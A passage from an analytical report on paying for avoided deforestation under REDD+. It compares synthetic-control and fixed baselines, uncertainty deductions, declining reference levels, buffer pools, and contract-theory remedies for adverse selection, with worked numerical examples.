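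Both results can be right. The synthetic control removes the effect that national reforms had everywhere, while the second method cannot separate that effect from the provincial programme's. A donor paying for what East Kalimantan added to national policy has little evidence of a reduction to pay for. Paying Indonesia for the national reforms would require a different comparison, and Indonesia without those reforms cannot be observed.

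If a province carries out national policy well, at considerable expense, and other provinces do the same, a baseline calculated from them would also leave it with no credits to sell. It might have less reason to support the policy, or might even gain if enforcement failed elsewhere. West and colleagues warn that people could deliberately degrade comparison areas to make a project look better, and a national government would have more power to do this than a project developer.

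### What the recipient cannot know in advance

Swinfield and colleagues want schemes to issue credits only after such a comparison, an approach known as after-the-fact certification. The recipient must therefore spend money on protection before it knows its baseline.

In the synthetic-control example, the developer can influence the 75 hectares cleared in the project but not the clearing in areas A and B. At $5 a tonne and the Amazon Fund's carbon figure, each avoided hectare is worth $1,835. If the weighted average turns out to be 90 hectares, the project earns about $28,000 a year. For the same work, it would earn about $119,000 at 140 hectares and nothing at 70.

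A fixed baseline also carries a risk for the developer. If the baseline is 120 hectares and a rise in crop prices pushes clearing in the project to 130 despite good patrols, the developer earns nothing. With a baseline calculated afterwards, the developer might still be paid, because the same price rise would probably increase clearing in the comparison areas too. As with a price adjustment at the end of the period, the recipient gives up a known target for some protection against events it can't control.

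This protection also covers unforeseen threats. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Helping tropical forest protection keep up with a fast-changing world*, notes that fire accounted for 42% of global tree-cover loss in 2025, more than double its share twenty years earlier. A baseline fixed in 2012 from the previous decade's clearing would not have reflected this increase.

Waiting for the comparison need not delay payment much, because any results-based scheme has to measure actual clearing first. Financing the work before then is harder. Rau and colleagues report that projects often need a lot of money at the start and wait about five years for revenue from credits. A lender may accept a forecast with a fixed baseline as security but refuse a promise to calculate the baseline later.

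A scheme could offer a choice, as the UK's Woodland Carbon Code does by letting landowners take credits based on a forecast or wait for verified ones that are worth more. A forest donor could similarly pay for patrols with a grant and use the after-the-fact calculation only for a bonus. The donor can also bear the remaining uncertainty better than any single recipient, since errors in different places partly cancel out across many agreements. This helps only with random errors, because signing more agreements does not correct a method that is too generous everywhere.

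Some of the gain in accuracy may be possible with a fixed target. *Fewer Credits, More Credibility*, a 2025 master's thesis by Pankhurst, applied Verra's newer rules to older projects in Colombia. Those rules base forecasts on clearing across a whole jurisdiction instead of a reference area that the developer picks. The new baselines were on average 80% more conservative than the old ones, and the resulting forecasts of avoided deforestation were close to the after-the-fact estimates. The thesis covers only one country, and the new baselines would still miss an unexpected change in clearing. But a national government has few good comparisons and needs to plan a budget, so a forecast made by someone else may be more practical than a baseline calculated afterwards.

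## Paying only for reductions below a stricter level

Any forecast of business as usual will be wrong by some amount. A payer can allow for this by crediting only part of the gap between the reference level and actual emissions. It can take off a fixed percentage, lower the level every year, or deduct more when measurements are less certain.

The example country's ten-year average gives it a reference level of 100 Mt, and it emits 60 Mt a year during the crediting period. At $5 a tonne, the corrections have these effects:

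| Correction | Credits (Mt a year) | Payment a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | $200 million |
| World Bank deduction for uncertainty | 36.8 | $184 million |
| ART deduction for uncertainty | 34 | $170 million |
| 20% off the reductions | 32 | $160 million |
| Level falls by 5 Mt a year, starting at 95 Mt | 25 | $125 million |
| 20% off the level | 20 | $100 million |

The two uncertainty deductions assume that the country knows its emissions to within 20%.

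### A fixed discount

A scheme can apply a discount of d to the reference level or to the reductions:

credits = (1 − d) × reference level − actual emissions

credits = (1 − d) × (reference level − actual emissions)

With a 20% discount, the first formula lowers the level to 80 Mt and cuts the credits from 40 to 20 Mt. The second cuts them to 32 Mt.

For a donor, the second formula amounts to a lower price, because paying $5 a tonne for 32 of the 40 Mt costs the same as paying $4 a tonne for all of them. The formula matters more to a company that offsets its own emissions, which receives fewer credits and so can emit less. The atmosphere is no worse off as long as at least 32 of the 40 Mt are real reductions.

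Under the first formula, the country receives nothing for the first 20 Mt of reductions and the full $5 for every tonne after that. A country confident of getting well below 80 Mt keeps its full incentive to cut further. But a country that can only reach 85 Mt earns nothing and may not try. The second formula would pay it for 12 Mt.

If business as usual was really 80 Mt, a 20% discount on the level removes all 20 Mt of false reductions, while the same discount on the reductions still leaves 12 Mt too many. If business as usual was 100 Mt, discounting the level denies the country payment for half of its real reductions. The payer can't tell which figure is right, so the choice of discount depends partly on whether it would rather risk paying for false reductions or failing to pay for real ones.

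### A level that falls every year

In the example, the level falls from 95 Mt in the first crediting year to 75 Mt in the fifth. It averages 85 Mt, so the country receives an average of 25 Mt of credits a year. Its annual payment drops from $175 million in the first year to $75 million in the fifth. If the schedule continued, the level would reach 60 Mt in the eighth year, and the country would then earn nothing without further cuts.

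A schedule announced in advance avoids the ratchet effect, because the reference level falls by the same amount whatever the country does. The country can therefore earn a credit for an extra tonne of reductions without lowering its future reference levels.

A level's starting point usually matters more than how fast it falls. The example country emitted 60 Mt in the last year before its agreement, so a level that starts at 95 Mt stays above the country's actual emissions that year for seven years. A gentler decline changes very little. If the level fell by 1 Mt a year from 99 Mt, it would average 97 Mt and the country would still receive 37 Mt of credits.

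Lowering the reference level over time makes the forecast more accurate where clearing is falling for other reasons. In the 44 countries where Gamarra and colleagues found no trend, it would instead mean asking the government for a growing unpaid contribution. That may be fair to ask of a middle-income country, but it wouldn't make the forecast more accurate.

The Paris Agreement's carbon market, known as the Article 6.4 mechanism, uses baselines that start lower and then decline. Governments agreed its main rules at Glasgow in 2021, in decision 3/CMA.3. The rules call for baselines below business as usual, and a method that relies on historical emissions must adjust those emissions downwards. In 2025 the mechanism's Supervisory Body adopted a standard that requires baselines to tighten over time.

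A baseline can remain above business as usual even after a downward adjustment. If the historical average is 100 Mt and business as usual is 70 Mt, a 10% adjustment sets the baseline at 90 Mt, which is still 20 Mt too high. Somebody still has to estimate business as usual to know whether the adjustment was large enough.

A lower baseline also doesn't correct errors in estimating what happens after a project starts. In October 2026 the Supervisory Body approved two methods for crediting efficient cookstoves, which are supposed to reduce how much firewood people cut. In *New Rules, Old Questions*, written for the campaign group Global Forest Coalition, University of Southern California students Arias, Kumbar and Yang (2026) point out that households may not use a new stove consistently and may keep the old one. They add that the credits depend on assumptions about how much wood people would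 have cut and whether it would have grown back, which resembles the problem of forecasting deforestation.

### A deduction that grows with uncertainty

A scheme can instead assess how precisely the country has measured its reductions. In *What is the risk of overestimating emission reductions from forests*, Neeff (2021) examined what 18 countries had reported to the World Bank's Carbon Fund. Most reported the area of forest lost to within 20% and the carbon per hectare to within 5–15%. More than half put the uncertainty in their past emissions at 10–30%. Emissions from forest degradation were harder to measure, and most countries knew them only to within 40–60%.

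These percentages are half-widths of 90% confidence intervals, so an estimate of 100 Mt with an uncertainty of 20% has an interval from 80 to 120 Mt. Neeff calls the fund's countries a best case, because they could get technical help and reviewers checked their methods. Many countries report little or nothing about uncertainty to the UN.

Reductions are more uncertain than emissions, because a country calculates them by subtracting one uncertain number from another. If the half-widths are a for the reference level and b for actual emissions, the half-width for the reductions is

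√(a² + b² − 2ρab)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. A country normally uses the same figure for carbon per hectare in both periods, so part of any error in that figure cancels out. The errors in area are mostly independent. Neeff calculates that ρ is usually between 0.3 and 0.7.

For the example country, 20% uncertainty means half-widths of 20 Mt for the reference level and 12 Mt for actual emissions. With ρ at 0.4, the half-width for the reductions is √(400 + 144 − 192), or 18.8 Mt. That is 47% of the 40 Mt reduction, more than double the 20% uncertainty in each emissions figure.

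*Monte Carlo Simulation Tools for REDD+ Uncertainty Estimates* gives ART's formula:

deduction = (reductions + removals) × 0.524417 × h ÷ 1.645006

In this formula, h is the half-width of the 90% confidence interval as a percentage of the estimate. Dividing h by 1.645 converts it into a standard deviation. The other constant is 0.524 because a normally distributed quantity has a 30% chance of being more than 0.524 standard deviations above its average. The deduction therefore lowers the chance that measurement error has caused over-crediting from 50% to 30%.

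The two constants combine to 0.319, so an uncertainty of 47% leads to a deduction of 15%. The example country loses 6 Mt and receives credits for 34 Mt. If it collected better data and halved the uncertainty in its emissions to 10%, it would lose only 3 Mt. The extra credits would be worth $15 million a year, enough to pay for many sample plots.

Under TREES 2.0, a country calculates h by simulation, according to *REDD+ Uncertainty Training*. It draws a random value for each input from its plausible range, recalculates the result, and repeats this at least 10,000 times. The spread of the results gives the confidence interval.

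The choice of 30% is a policy decision. Neeff calculated deductions for several levels of risk, and the same method gives these results for the example country:

| Accepted risk that measurement error causes over-crediting | Deduction (Mt) | Credits (Mt) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.8 | 21.2 |
| 10% | 14.6 | 25.4 |
| 20% | 9.6 | 30.4 |
| 30% (ART) | 6.0 | 34.0 |
| 40% | 2.9 | 37.1 |

The World Bank's Carbon Fund uses steps instead of a formula:

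| Uncertainty in the reductions | Deduction |
|---|---|
| 15% or less | None |
| More than 15%, up to 30% | 4% |
| More than 30%, up to 60% | 8% |
| More than 60%, up to 100% | 12% |
| More than 100% | 15% |

At 47% uncertainty, the example country loses 8%, or 3.2 Mt, which is about half of what it loses under ART's formula. The remaining risk of over-crediting is about 39%.

The two methods differ most when the reduction is small. If the country's emissions had fallen only to 90 Mt, its reduction of 10 Mt would have a half-width of about 21 Mt. ART's formula would deduct 6.7 Mt and leave 3.3 Mt. The Carbon Fund would deduct 1.5 Mt and leave 8.5 Mt. The risk that measurement error had caused over-crediting would then be 45%, not much better than with no deduction. ART's approach seems clearly better here, because small reductions are the hardest to distinguish from error.

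*REDD+ Uncertainty Training* defends the World Bank's 15% maximum on the grounds that it lets countries report high uncertainty without extra punishment. This is a benefit, since countries with poor data have a reason to hide their uncertainty. But the maximum also means that a country gains nothing by reducing its uncertainty from 300% to 150%.

### What the deduction leaves out

These deductions cover errors in measuring the forest. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility's *Guidelines on Uncertainty Analysis* (2020), for example, deal with errors in the area of forest change and in emissions per hectare. Neither kind of error concerns what would have happened without the payment. If business as usual was 70 Mt, the example country avoided 10 Mt, but it still receives credits for 34 Mt after ART's deduction. With perfect satellite maps it would receive credits for 40 Mt, because the deduction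 would disappear.

The deductions also cover only random measurement errors, and a biased method can still give very consistent results. Neeff gives the example of countries that measure forest degradation from thinner tree cover in satellite images. They can estimate the area of thinner cover fairly precisely, but they have to assume how much carbon the forest has lost, and the confidence interval does not include any error in that assumption.

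Ordinary year-to-year variation is also missing. Gamarra and colleagues, including Neeff, found an average gap of 69% between clearing in a five-year reference period and in the next five years. If such gaps follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is about 86% of the reference level. Keeping the risk of over-crediting at ART's 30% would then require deducting about 45 Mt from a level of 100 Mt, and the example country would lose all of its credits. With a ten-year reference period, the deduction would be about 37 Mt, leaving 3 Mt of credits.

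This calculation is rough, since the gaps also reflect trends and successful forest policies. But even a third of that deduction would be more than twice what ART deducts for measurement error. According to Neeff, most of the Carbon Fund's programmes expected to cut emissions by 10–40% of their reference levels. If they achieved that, a full deduction would leave very few with anything to sell. Programmes could absorb the deduction for measurement error and still have something to sell, but it is probably the smaller part of the correction.

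Neeff argues instead that deductions may be too large when a payer has many agreements. If each of ten similar programmes has a one-in-three chance of receiving too many credits, the chance that more than half do is about 7%. With twenty programmes, it is about 4%. Random errors partly cancel out across the group, but every deduction lowers the total credited. If deductions average 20%, forest programmes receive 20% less money and their contribution looks smaller than it was.

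This argument is convincing for random measurement errors. A donor that funds twenty countries could reasonably pay according to the central estimates and spend the savings on better data. The argument doesn't apply to errors in the reference levels, which don't cancel out because countries with generous levels are more likely to join.

### Whether applicants can undo the discount

The main objection to a flat discount is that it treats an honest reference level and an inflated one alike, and that a government which expects the discount can ask for a higher level to begin with. The arithmetic supports this. If a country wants a level of 100 Mt after a 20% discount, it needs to submit 125 Mt. Two countries that each emit 60 Mt could then fare as follows:

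| | Honest country | Exaggerating country |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual (Mt) | 100 | 80 |
| Submitted level (Mt) | 100 | 125 |
| Level after discount (Mt) | 80 | 100 |
| Credits (Mt) | 20 | 40 |
| Real reductions (Mt) | 40 | 20 |

The honest country made twice the real reductions but receives half the credits. If the discount applies to the reductions instead, a smaller exaggeration is enough to offset it. A level of 110 Mt brings the credits back to 40 Mt, which is 80% of the 50 Mt gap between the level and actual emissions.

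A discount makes exaggeration slightly less profitable. Each extra tonne on the submitted level earns 0.8 credits instead of one under either version of the 20% discount. An uncertainty deduction has hardly any effect. If the example country raised its level from 100 to 125 Mt and reported the same percentage uncertainty, ART's deduction would grow by only 1.3 Mt, and the country would keep 95% of the gain.

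The more freely a government can choose its reference level, the more it can exploit this. When a scheme fixes the averaging period and outsiders can check the area cleared, a government cannot raise its average by a quarter because it expects a discount. A flat discount can therefore be useful alongside a strict formula. It is much less useful when the level includes a forecast or an adjustment for national circumstances, and these are the levels that most need correction.

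Three of the national reference levels described earlier show how unevenly a flat discount would work:

| Country and years | Reference level (Mt a year) | Emissions (Mt a year) | Credits without a discount | With 20% off the level | With 20% off the reductions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2014–2015 | 908 | 281 | 627 | 445 | 502 |
| Guyana, if emissions stay at their 2018–2022 average | 32.7 | 11.0 | 21.7 | 15.2 | 17.4 |
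| Papua New Guinea, 2014–2015 | 44.2 | 39.7 | 4.5 | 0 | 3.6 |

A 20% discount on the level removes all of Papua New Guinea's credits but still leaves Guyana with credits for 15.2 Mt a year, even though its emissions have not changed. Cancelling Guyana's whole upward adjustment would require a 66% discount. Brazil offered such a small part of its claimed reductions to the Green Climate Fund that a discount of about two thirds would not have changed its payment.

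The discount removes the largest share of reported reductions from countries whose reductions are small compared with their levels. This is partly reasonable because random variation could easily explain a small reduction. But a large reported reduction can come from a very inflated level, and then the discount leaves most of the excess.

A much larger discount could correct the total number of credits without making the scheme fairer to individual projects. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* estimates that 25% of the credits from the avoided-deforestation projects it covers represent real reductions. A 75% discount would match the number of credits for those projects to that estimate, but a project whose credits were all real would lose three quarters of its income from them. It might leave the scheme, while a project that had done nothing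 could stay and sell its remaining credits.

A scheme can also accept a cautious number in place of evidence that reductions are additional. The TREES 3.0 draft automatically accepted reductions in heavily forested countries as additional, partly because its method counts only 0.05% of the forest's carbon stock a year. Schneider and colleagues object that these countries do not have to show any immediate threat to their forests. They cite an analysis of 310 heavily forested areas, 43% of which faced less deforestation than in the past. For Guyana, 0.05% of the stock is still about 10.9 Mt a year, almost as much as the country emits.

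They propose tests based more directly on the country's situation. A government would have to describe new or stronger measures and show that these could reduce clearing by much more than it normally varies. It would also have to show that the money from credits could pay for the measures, and it would receive no credits if it failed to carry them out. Where several donors had paid for the same measures, the scheme would divide the reductions among the donors instead of crediting them all to carbon buyers. These tests require more judgment than a percentage, but a government can't pass them just by submitting a higher level.

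The payer could also use the lowest of several candidate levels, which Neeff mentions as a cautious way to choose between averages, trend lines and models. In the example, the ten-year average is 100 Mt, the five-year average is 84 Mt and the ten-year trend line averages 57.7 Mt. If the payer calculates all three, the country gains nothing by arguing for a higher average, because the trend line still determines the level. But the rule is hard to exploit mainly because it is so strict that, in this example, the country receives no credits even if it made real reductions.

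### Holding credits back instead of cancelling them

In *Embracing imperfection*, Cabiyo and Field (2025) look for a way to be cautious without permanently penalising good programmes. They point out that many carbon standards deduct a flat 10% or less for uncertainty and never return it, even if later evidence supports the original estimate. ART is partly an exception, since version 2.0 of TREES lets a country recover deducted credits if its uncertainty falls during the crediting period.

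Registries, which issue and track credits, already use buffer pools to cover fires and other losses of stored carbon. Each project puts some of its credits into a common pool, and the registry cancels credits from the pool when a forest burns. Cabiyo and Field suggest extending these pools to cover calculation errors. A registry would issue credits at the low end of the uncertainty range, hold back the rest, and release them if better methods confirmed the estimate.

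For the example country, the low end of the range is 21.2 Mt, so the registry would hold back 18.8 Mt. If a better method later put the reduction at 40 Mt, the country would receive all of the held credits. If the new estimate were 30 Mt, the country would receive 8.8 Mt and the registry would cancel the other 10 Mt. If it were only 10 Mt, the registry would have issued 11.2 Mt too many and would have to cancel that many credits from the pool.

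This answers part of the objection to flat discounts, because an honest country can eventually be paid in full and a country that exaggerates may lose the credits it hoped to gain. It also makes the country's income uncertain, and Cabiyo and Field acknowledge that investors would have to speculate on how many credits a project would finally receive.

The pool works only if the errors are reasonably balanced, because if most members have too many credits, there are not enough left over to cover the shortfall. In California's forest offset programme, projects contribute up to about 20% of their credits to a pool meant for fire, drought and bankruptcy. *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates over-crediting of 30.0 Mt, more than the 24.6 Mt that the pool held in October 2020. Even the low end of the estimate, 20.5 Mt, would have used up 83% of the pool.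 Cabiyo and Field agree that schemes must correct systematic bias before such insurance can work well.

It also matters who decides that the credits were wrong. In their view, the simplest test is whether the newest version of the rules would still have produced those credits. But most registries earn a fee on each credit they issue or retire, so they have a financial reason to avoid rules that would reduce the number. Cabiyo also has an interest, since he works for Carbon Direct, a company that benefits when carbon markets function well.

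New evidence can settle only some of the uncertainty about forests. Better maps may show within a few years that a country cleared 10% less land than it reported. Business as usual will still be unobservable, so a registry that waits to release credits has to decide in advance what evidence of it would suffice. A comparison with similar forest might be enough for a project or a province, but for a whole country the registry could wait indefinitely for good enough evidence.

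## Contracts for paying a country that knows more than the payer

Discounts, declining levels and held-back credits all treat the reference level as a forecast that may be wrong. The country usually has a better forecast than the payer and a better idea of what a reduction would cost.

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies deals between parties with unequal information. One result of that inequality is adverse selection, in which an offer attracts mainly the recipients it would overpay, because they know their own situation better than the payer does. The surplus a recipient keeps because of what it alone knows is called an information rent.

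Moral hazard is the risk that a recipient makes less effort after signing because the payer can't see what it does. Paying for results largely deals with this. A donor that pays per tonne of avoided emissions doesn't need to know whether anyone patrols the forest, as it would if it paid for patrols in advance. But the country then bears the risk of droughts and price booms, and the donor needs a reference level, which creates a risk of adverse selection.

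### Two countries and one reference level

Suppose that two countries, Low and High, would emit 60 Mt and 100 Mt a year without payment. Each can cut 30 Mt at a cost of $3 a tonne. A donor pays $5 for each tonne below the reference level, and since it can't tell the countries apart, it offers both the same level. A country that makes the cut and ends up below the level gains:

gain = price × reduction − cost − price × (business as usual − reference level)

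The cut is worth $150 million at the donor's price and costs the country $90 million, a profit of $60 million. The profit falls by $5 million for each 1 Mt that the reference level is below business as usual. A country therefore makes the cut only if the level is no more than 12 Mt below business as usual, assuming it takes part when it just breaks even.

| Common level (Mt) | Who cuts emissions | Payment a year | Real reduction (Mt) | Cost per real tonne |
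|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Low | $150 million | 30 | $5.00 |
| 80 | Low | $250 million | 30 | $8.33 |
| 87 | Low | $285 million | 30 | $9.50 |
| 88 | Both | $380 million | 60 | $6.33 |
| 90 | Both | $400 million | 60 | $6.67 |
| 100 | Both | $500 million | 60 | $8.33 |

A level of 80 Mt is right on average, but it attracts only the country for which it is 20 Mt too high. Tightening the level from 100 to 88 Mt saves the donor $120 million a year without losing any reductions. Tightening it by another 1 Mt makes High drop out, and the cost of each real tonne rises by half. A stricter level saves money until it excludes the countries with the highest business-as-usual emissions, and the donor doesn't know where that point is.

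With the reference level at 60 Mt, the donor pays less per tonne but gets only half the reductions. Raising the level to 88 Mt buys another 30 Mt of reductions for an extra $230 million, or $7.67 a tonne. A donor that can find real reductions elsewhere for less than that should keep the level at 60 Mt and accept that High will not take part.

With a reference level of 88 Mt, Low receives $290 million for a cut that cost it $90 million. If the donor had known Low's business-as-usual emissions, it could have offered a level of 48 Mt and paid $90 million. The other $200 million is Low's information rent, which it can earn without saying anything false.

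*The Trouble With Voluntary Emissions Trading* (Millard-Ball, 2012) uses a more general form of the same participation condition. It adds that a country may sign up without intending to cut anything, because it owes nothing if its emissions exceed the level. High could join at 80 Mt and present its already planned policies as its contribution. The number of countries in a scheme is therefore poor evidence of how many it has influenced.

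A lower price can make the selection worse. At a level of 90 Mt, High has 20 Mt of credits to sell. If the donor cuts its price from $5 to $4, High would earn $80 million, less than its reduction costs, so it drops out. The donor now pays Low $240 million for 30 Mt, and the cost per real tonne rises from $6.67 to $8.00. Van Benthem and Kerr (2011), in *Bigger is Better*, reach the same conclusion with a model of forest owners. Owners who would have kept their forest anyway accept any positive price, so a discount removes real reductions and leaves the spurious ones. This is another argument against taking a percentage off the reductions, which amounts to paying a lower price. In their model, a stricter baseline generally improves the quality of the credits, though it also reduces participation.

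### Evidence that the overpaid join first

The clearest historical case is the US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulphur dioxide from power plants and let some generating units join voluntarily. Millard-Ball cites research by Montero which found that units were more likely to join if their baselines were above what they would have emitted anyway. Sulphur dioxide emissions rose as a result, and the damage outweighed the savings from cheaper pollution control.

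Millard-Ball simulated a similar scheme for transport in developing countries. Any baseline that persuaded more than a negligible number of countries to act was also very generous to others. In most scenarios, more than 75% of the credits represented no real reduction, and transfers could exceed $10 billion a year. This happened because transport emissions in fast-growing economies are hard to predict. These results are simulated and come from another sector, but Gamarra and colleagues found large gaps between successive periods, which suggests that forest clearing is no easier to predict.

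VoxDev reports on research into Chinese manufacturers in the Clean Development Mechanism, a UN scheme that let projects in developing countries sell carbon credits. The researchers found a 49% increase in emissions. They attribute 70% of it to selection, because fast-growing firms were more likely to take part, and 30% to firms expanding as they became more efficient, though this split depends on their model. Selection works differently in forest schemes, where a historical average favours countries with falling emissions, but in both cases participants differ from non-participants before the scheme has had any effect.

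There is little evidence of adverse selection because researchers rarely know what participants would have done otherwise. Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by studying wind farms, which can be ranked using a few characteristics, but national forest policies are much harder to rank. The most direct study of forests, by Garcia and Sanford, found no systematic evidence that governments had exploited predictable errors in reference levels. There is good reason to expect adverse selection among countries, but the evidence for it is stronger in other sectors than in REDD+ itself.

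### Letting countries choose their contract

A donor that can't tell Low from High can offer a choice that leads them to reveal the difference. Suppose it drops the common level and offers two fixed payments:

- $90 million a year for emitting no more than 70 Mt
- $180 million a year for emitting no more than 30 Mt

High can only get down to 70 Mt, so it takes the smaller payment and breaks even. Low could take the $90 million without doing anything, because it would emit only 60 Mt anyway. The larger payment also leaves it $90 million after the cost of cutting, so adding a dollar is enough to make it choose the harder target. The donor gets the same 60 Mt of reductions for less:

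| Offer | Payment a year | Low's information rent | Cost per real tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level of 88 Mt at $5 a tonne | $380 million | $200 million | $6.33 |
| One level of 100 Mt at $3 a tonne | $300 million | $120 million | $5.00 |
| Choice of two targets | $270 million | $90 million | $4.50 |
| Separate levels, if the donor knew everything | $180 million | None | $3.00 |

The second row shows that a low price can work if the donor also raises the reference level, but both countries could turn down the contract if the donor misjudged their costs.

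Low still earns a rent when the donor offers a choice of targets, because Low can always pretend to be High. Each tonne that the donor buys from High costs $6, of which $3 covers High's costs and $3 goes to Low to stop it from taking High's offer. A donor that values a tonne at less than $6 would do better to buy nothing from High. In general, a payer offering such a menu deliberately buys less than it would if it knew as much as the country, to save on rents.

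Mason and Plantinga (2011), in *Contracting for Impure Public Goods*, design a menu for American landowners. Each contract combines a payment per acre of forest with what Plantinga's slides call a clawback, a lump sum that the landowner gives up:

payment = rate × forest area − clawback = rate × (forest area − clawback ÷ rate)

The clawback divided by the rate works like a baseline, except that the landowner picks it. Owners who would keep a lot of forest anyway can accept a large clawback in return for a high rate, while those who would keep little do better with a low rate and a small clawback. In a national simulation, increasing forest area by 50 million acres cost the government about $4 billion a year less with these contracts than with a uniform subsidy, or $80 a year less for each additional acre.

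Those savings may not carry over to countries. The simulation used detailed data on how landowners behave. A government dealing with thousands of owners needs to know only how their situations are distributed, but a forest donor deals with a few dozen countries, each unusual, and a mistake about one large country could undo the savings from the others.

### Paying for results or for policies

A menu can also let countries choose what the donor pays for. *Designing REDD+ Contracts to Resolve Additionality Issues* (Chiroleu-Assouline, Poudou and Roussel, 2017) compares contracts based on observed deforestation with contracts based on policies, such as creating protected areas or acting against illegal logging. Neither needs a reference level, because the payment depends only on what the donor can observe.

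The two types of contract create opposite incentives for countries to misrepresent how much forest they would clear. In the model's example, one country would clear 150 square kilometres without payment and another would clear 200. Under a results contract, the country with less clearing gains 5,250 units of money by posing as the other, while the country with more clearing would lose 5,750 by posing as the one with less. Under a policy contract, the country with more clearing gains 4,000 units by posing as the other. The payment for a policy compensates a country for the clearing it gives up, and in the model a country that clears a lot loses less by giving it up.

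If the donor offers both types of contract, these temptations partly offset each other. Countries that would clear less than about 175.5 square kilometres choose the results contract, and the rest choose the policy contract. The average information rent is then 1,480.5 units, compared with 2,416.6 under existing REDD+ rules and 2,000 to 2,333 if the donor offers only one type.

The benefit is mostly financial, since average clearing falls only from 120 to 118.7 square kilometres. The comparison with existing rules assumes that every country successfully claims the highest possible baseline, which fixed averaging rules prevent. Policy contracts also bring back moral hazard, because a government can pass a law against illegal logging and then not enforce it. The model assumes that the donor can monitor policies about as easily as it can monitor forests.

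### Larger areas

Another remedy makes it harder for recipients to use what they know. Suppose that Low and High are two provinces of one country, each with a reference level of 80 Mt. If they can join separately, only Low joins, and the donor pays $8.33 per real tonne. If the donor instead sets a single level of 160 Mt for the whole country, the excess in Low's level offsets the shortfall in High's. The country cuts 60 Mt and receives $300 million, or $5.00 per real tonne, of which $120 million is profit.

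Van Benthem and Kerr simulated this for forest plots. In their central case, owners would clear about 16 plots in every 100 without a payment. The scheme estimates how profitable each plot would be to clear, with some error, and sets baselines accordingly. They then varied how many plots shared a baseline:

| Plots sharing a baseline | Link between neighbouring plots | Spurious share of credits | Plots saved per 100 |
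|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 45% | 5.3 |
| 10 | None | 27% | 6.6 |
| 100 | None | 2% | 9.0 |
| 100 | Correlation of 0.9 | 18% | 7.3 |
| 100 | Correlation of 0.99 | 38% | 5.7 |

With perfect information, the scheme would save 9.2 plots. Grouping 100 plots gets almost all of that benefit when errors are independent, but much less when neighbouring plots have closely related profits and errors.

National reference levels are probably closer to the bottom of the table than the 2% in the middle would suggest. A change in the price of beef, the exchange rate or the government affects clearing across a whole country, so the errors don't cancel. Scale is still a good reason to prefer national programmes to individual projects, and to stop governments from enrolling only their most favourable provinces. But increasing the scale can't help much more once a country has enrolled all its forest.

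### Auctions

Buyers often use auctions to find the cheapest supplier when sellers know their costs better than buyers do. In a forest scheme, however, the cheapest credits may be the ones that represent no reductions.

Suppose the donor sets a common level of 90 Mt and buys credits from whichever country asks the lowest price. Supplying its 20 Mt of credits costs High $90 million, so it can't accept less than $4.50 a tonne. Low can sell 30 Mt without cutting anything, so it can accept almost any price. If the price falls below $3 a tonne, Low has no reason to make real cuts, and the donor buys only hot air.

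Auctions are better suited to actions whose additionality is in little doubt, such as planting trees on land that has been bare for decades. Among owners of standing forest, those who never intended to clear it can make the lowest bids. The donor could instead rank bids by cost per real tonne, but would again have to estimate business as usual.

Competition between countries may also be weak. A seller as large as Brazil would know that the donor could hardly buy a large reduction in deforestation without it, so it could ask for much more than its costs.

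### Paying for the forest that is still standing

A donor can avoid having to estimate business as usual by paying a yearly sum for every hectare of standing forest. The country then has no reference level to inflate, and clearing forest early would reduce its payment. Countries that have always protected their forests would also earn as much per hectare as those that have just begun.

In van Benthem and Kerr's model, such a payment produces the efficient amount of clearing, because every owner takes the value of the forest into account. But in their central case, the donor would pay for about 93 of every 100 plots to save nine, so each plot saved would cost about ten times the payment per plot.

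Van Benthem and Kerr conclude in *Scale and Transfers in International Emissions Offset Programs* that any policy acceptable to both rich and developing countries needs a stricter baseline, a discount or both. Otherwise, rich countries would pay more than the reductions are worth to them. They are therefore unlikely to make the full efficient payment, and a smaller one would protect only forest that was barely worth clearing.

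Some existing payments include a small amount for stock. At $5 a tonne, Guyana's upward adjustment of 0.1% is worth half a cent for every tonne of carbon dioxide its forest stores, or about $108 million in total, each year.

### When the owner can threaten to clear the forest

*The Market for Conservation and Other Hostages* (Harstad 2013) shows that a conservation deal can fail even when the buyer and the owner know everything about each other. The buyer wants the forest to stay as it is, so it has no reason to pay as long as the owner isn't clearing it, whereas most buyers want to use what they buy and gain nothing from waiting.

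If the owner is certain that the buyer will pay soon, it keeps the forest, and the buyer sees no need to pay. But a buyer that is certain the owner is about to clear hurries to pay, which gives the owner good reason to wait. The outcome in Harstad's model therefore depends on chance, and the buyer may pay in any period and the owner may clear.

Suppose clearing a forest is worth $100 million to its owner, a buyer would pay $150 million to protect it, and the interest rate is 10%. Waiting a year costs the owner $10 million in interest and offers a chance to gain $50 million, so the owner is willing to wait if the chance of a sale is at least 20%. If clearing becomes worth $120 million and the price stays the same, waiting costs $12 million and the possible gain falls to $30 million, so the chance has to be at least 40%. The buyer must then pay sooner on average to stop the owner from clearing.

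So the owner benefits from making the forest more profitable to clear, for instance by building a road into it, but not from making it more valuable to the buyer.

Harstad gives the example of villagers in Solomon Islands who agreed to protect dolphins in return for 2.4 million Solomon Islands dollars from the Earth Island Institute. After receiving little of the money, they killed as many as 900 dolphins.

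The argument assumes that the buyer is free to put off negotiating, which Harstad calls a strong and crucial assumption. Donors do sometimes pay while a forest is under little immediate threat, as Norway did in Guyana. Some of the predictions also changed between versions. Harstad wrote in the abstract of a 2011 version that conservation becomes less likely as its value rises, but in the 2013 version owners are more likely to clear when conservation is worth little to the buyer. The basic contradiction is more convincing than these details.

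Yearly results-based payments resemble a lease more than a purchase. Harstad finds that leasing has the same problem, but can work better than buying when clearing is very profitable and the buyer would find it expensive to protect the forest on its own. The second condition fits many foreign donors, which can't send their own guards. But the owner can threaten to clear the forest again each time the lease expires.

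### Promises that nobody can enforce

Most of these contracts assume that the payer can keep to its terms and that somebody can enforce them. Courts can largely ensure both when a government pays its own landowners, but both are often doubtful when one state pays another.

Menus depend heavily on the payer's promises. When Low chooses the harder target, it reveals that it would have emitted only about 60 Mt. At renewal, the donor will be tempted to offer Low $90 million instead of $180 million. If Low expects this, it may take the easy target from the start, much as the ratchet effect discourages countries from cutting emissions under an updated reference level. To prevent this, the donor has to promise credibly not to use what it learns.

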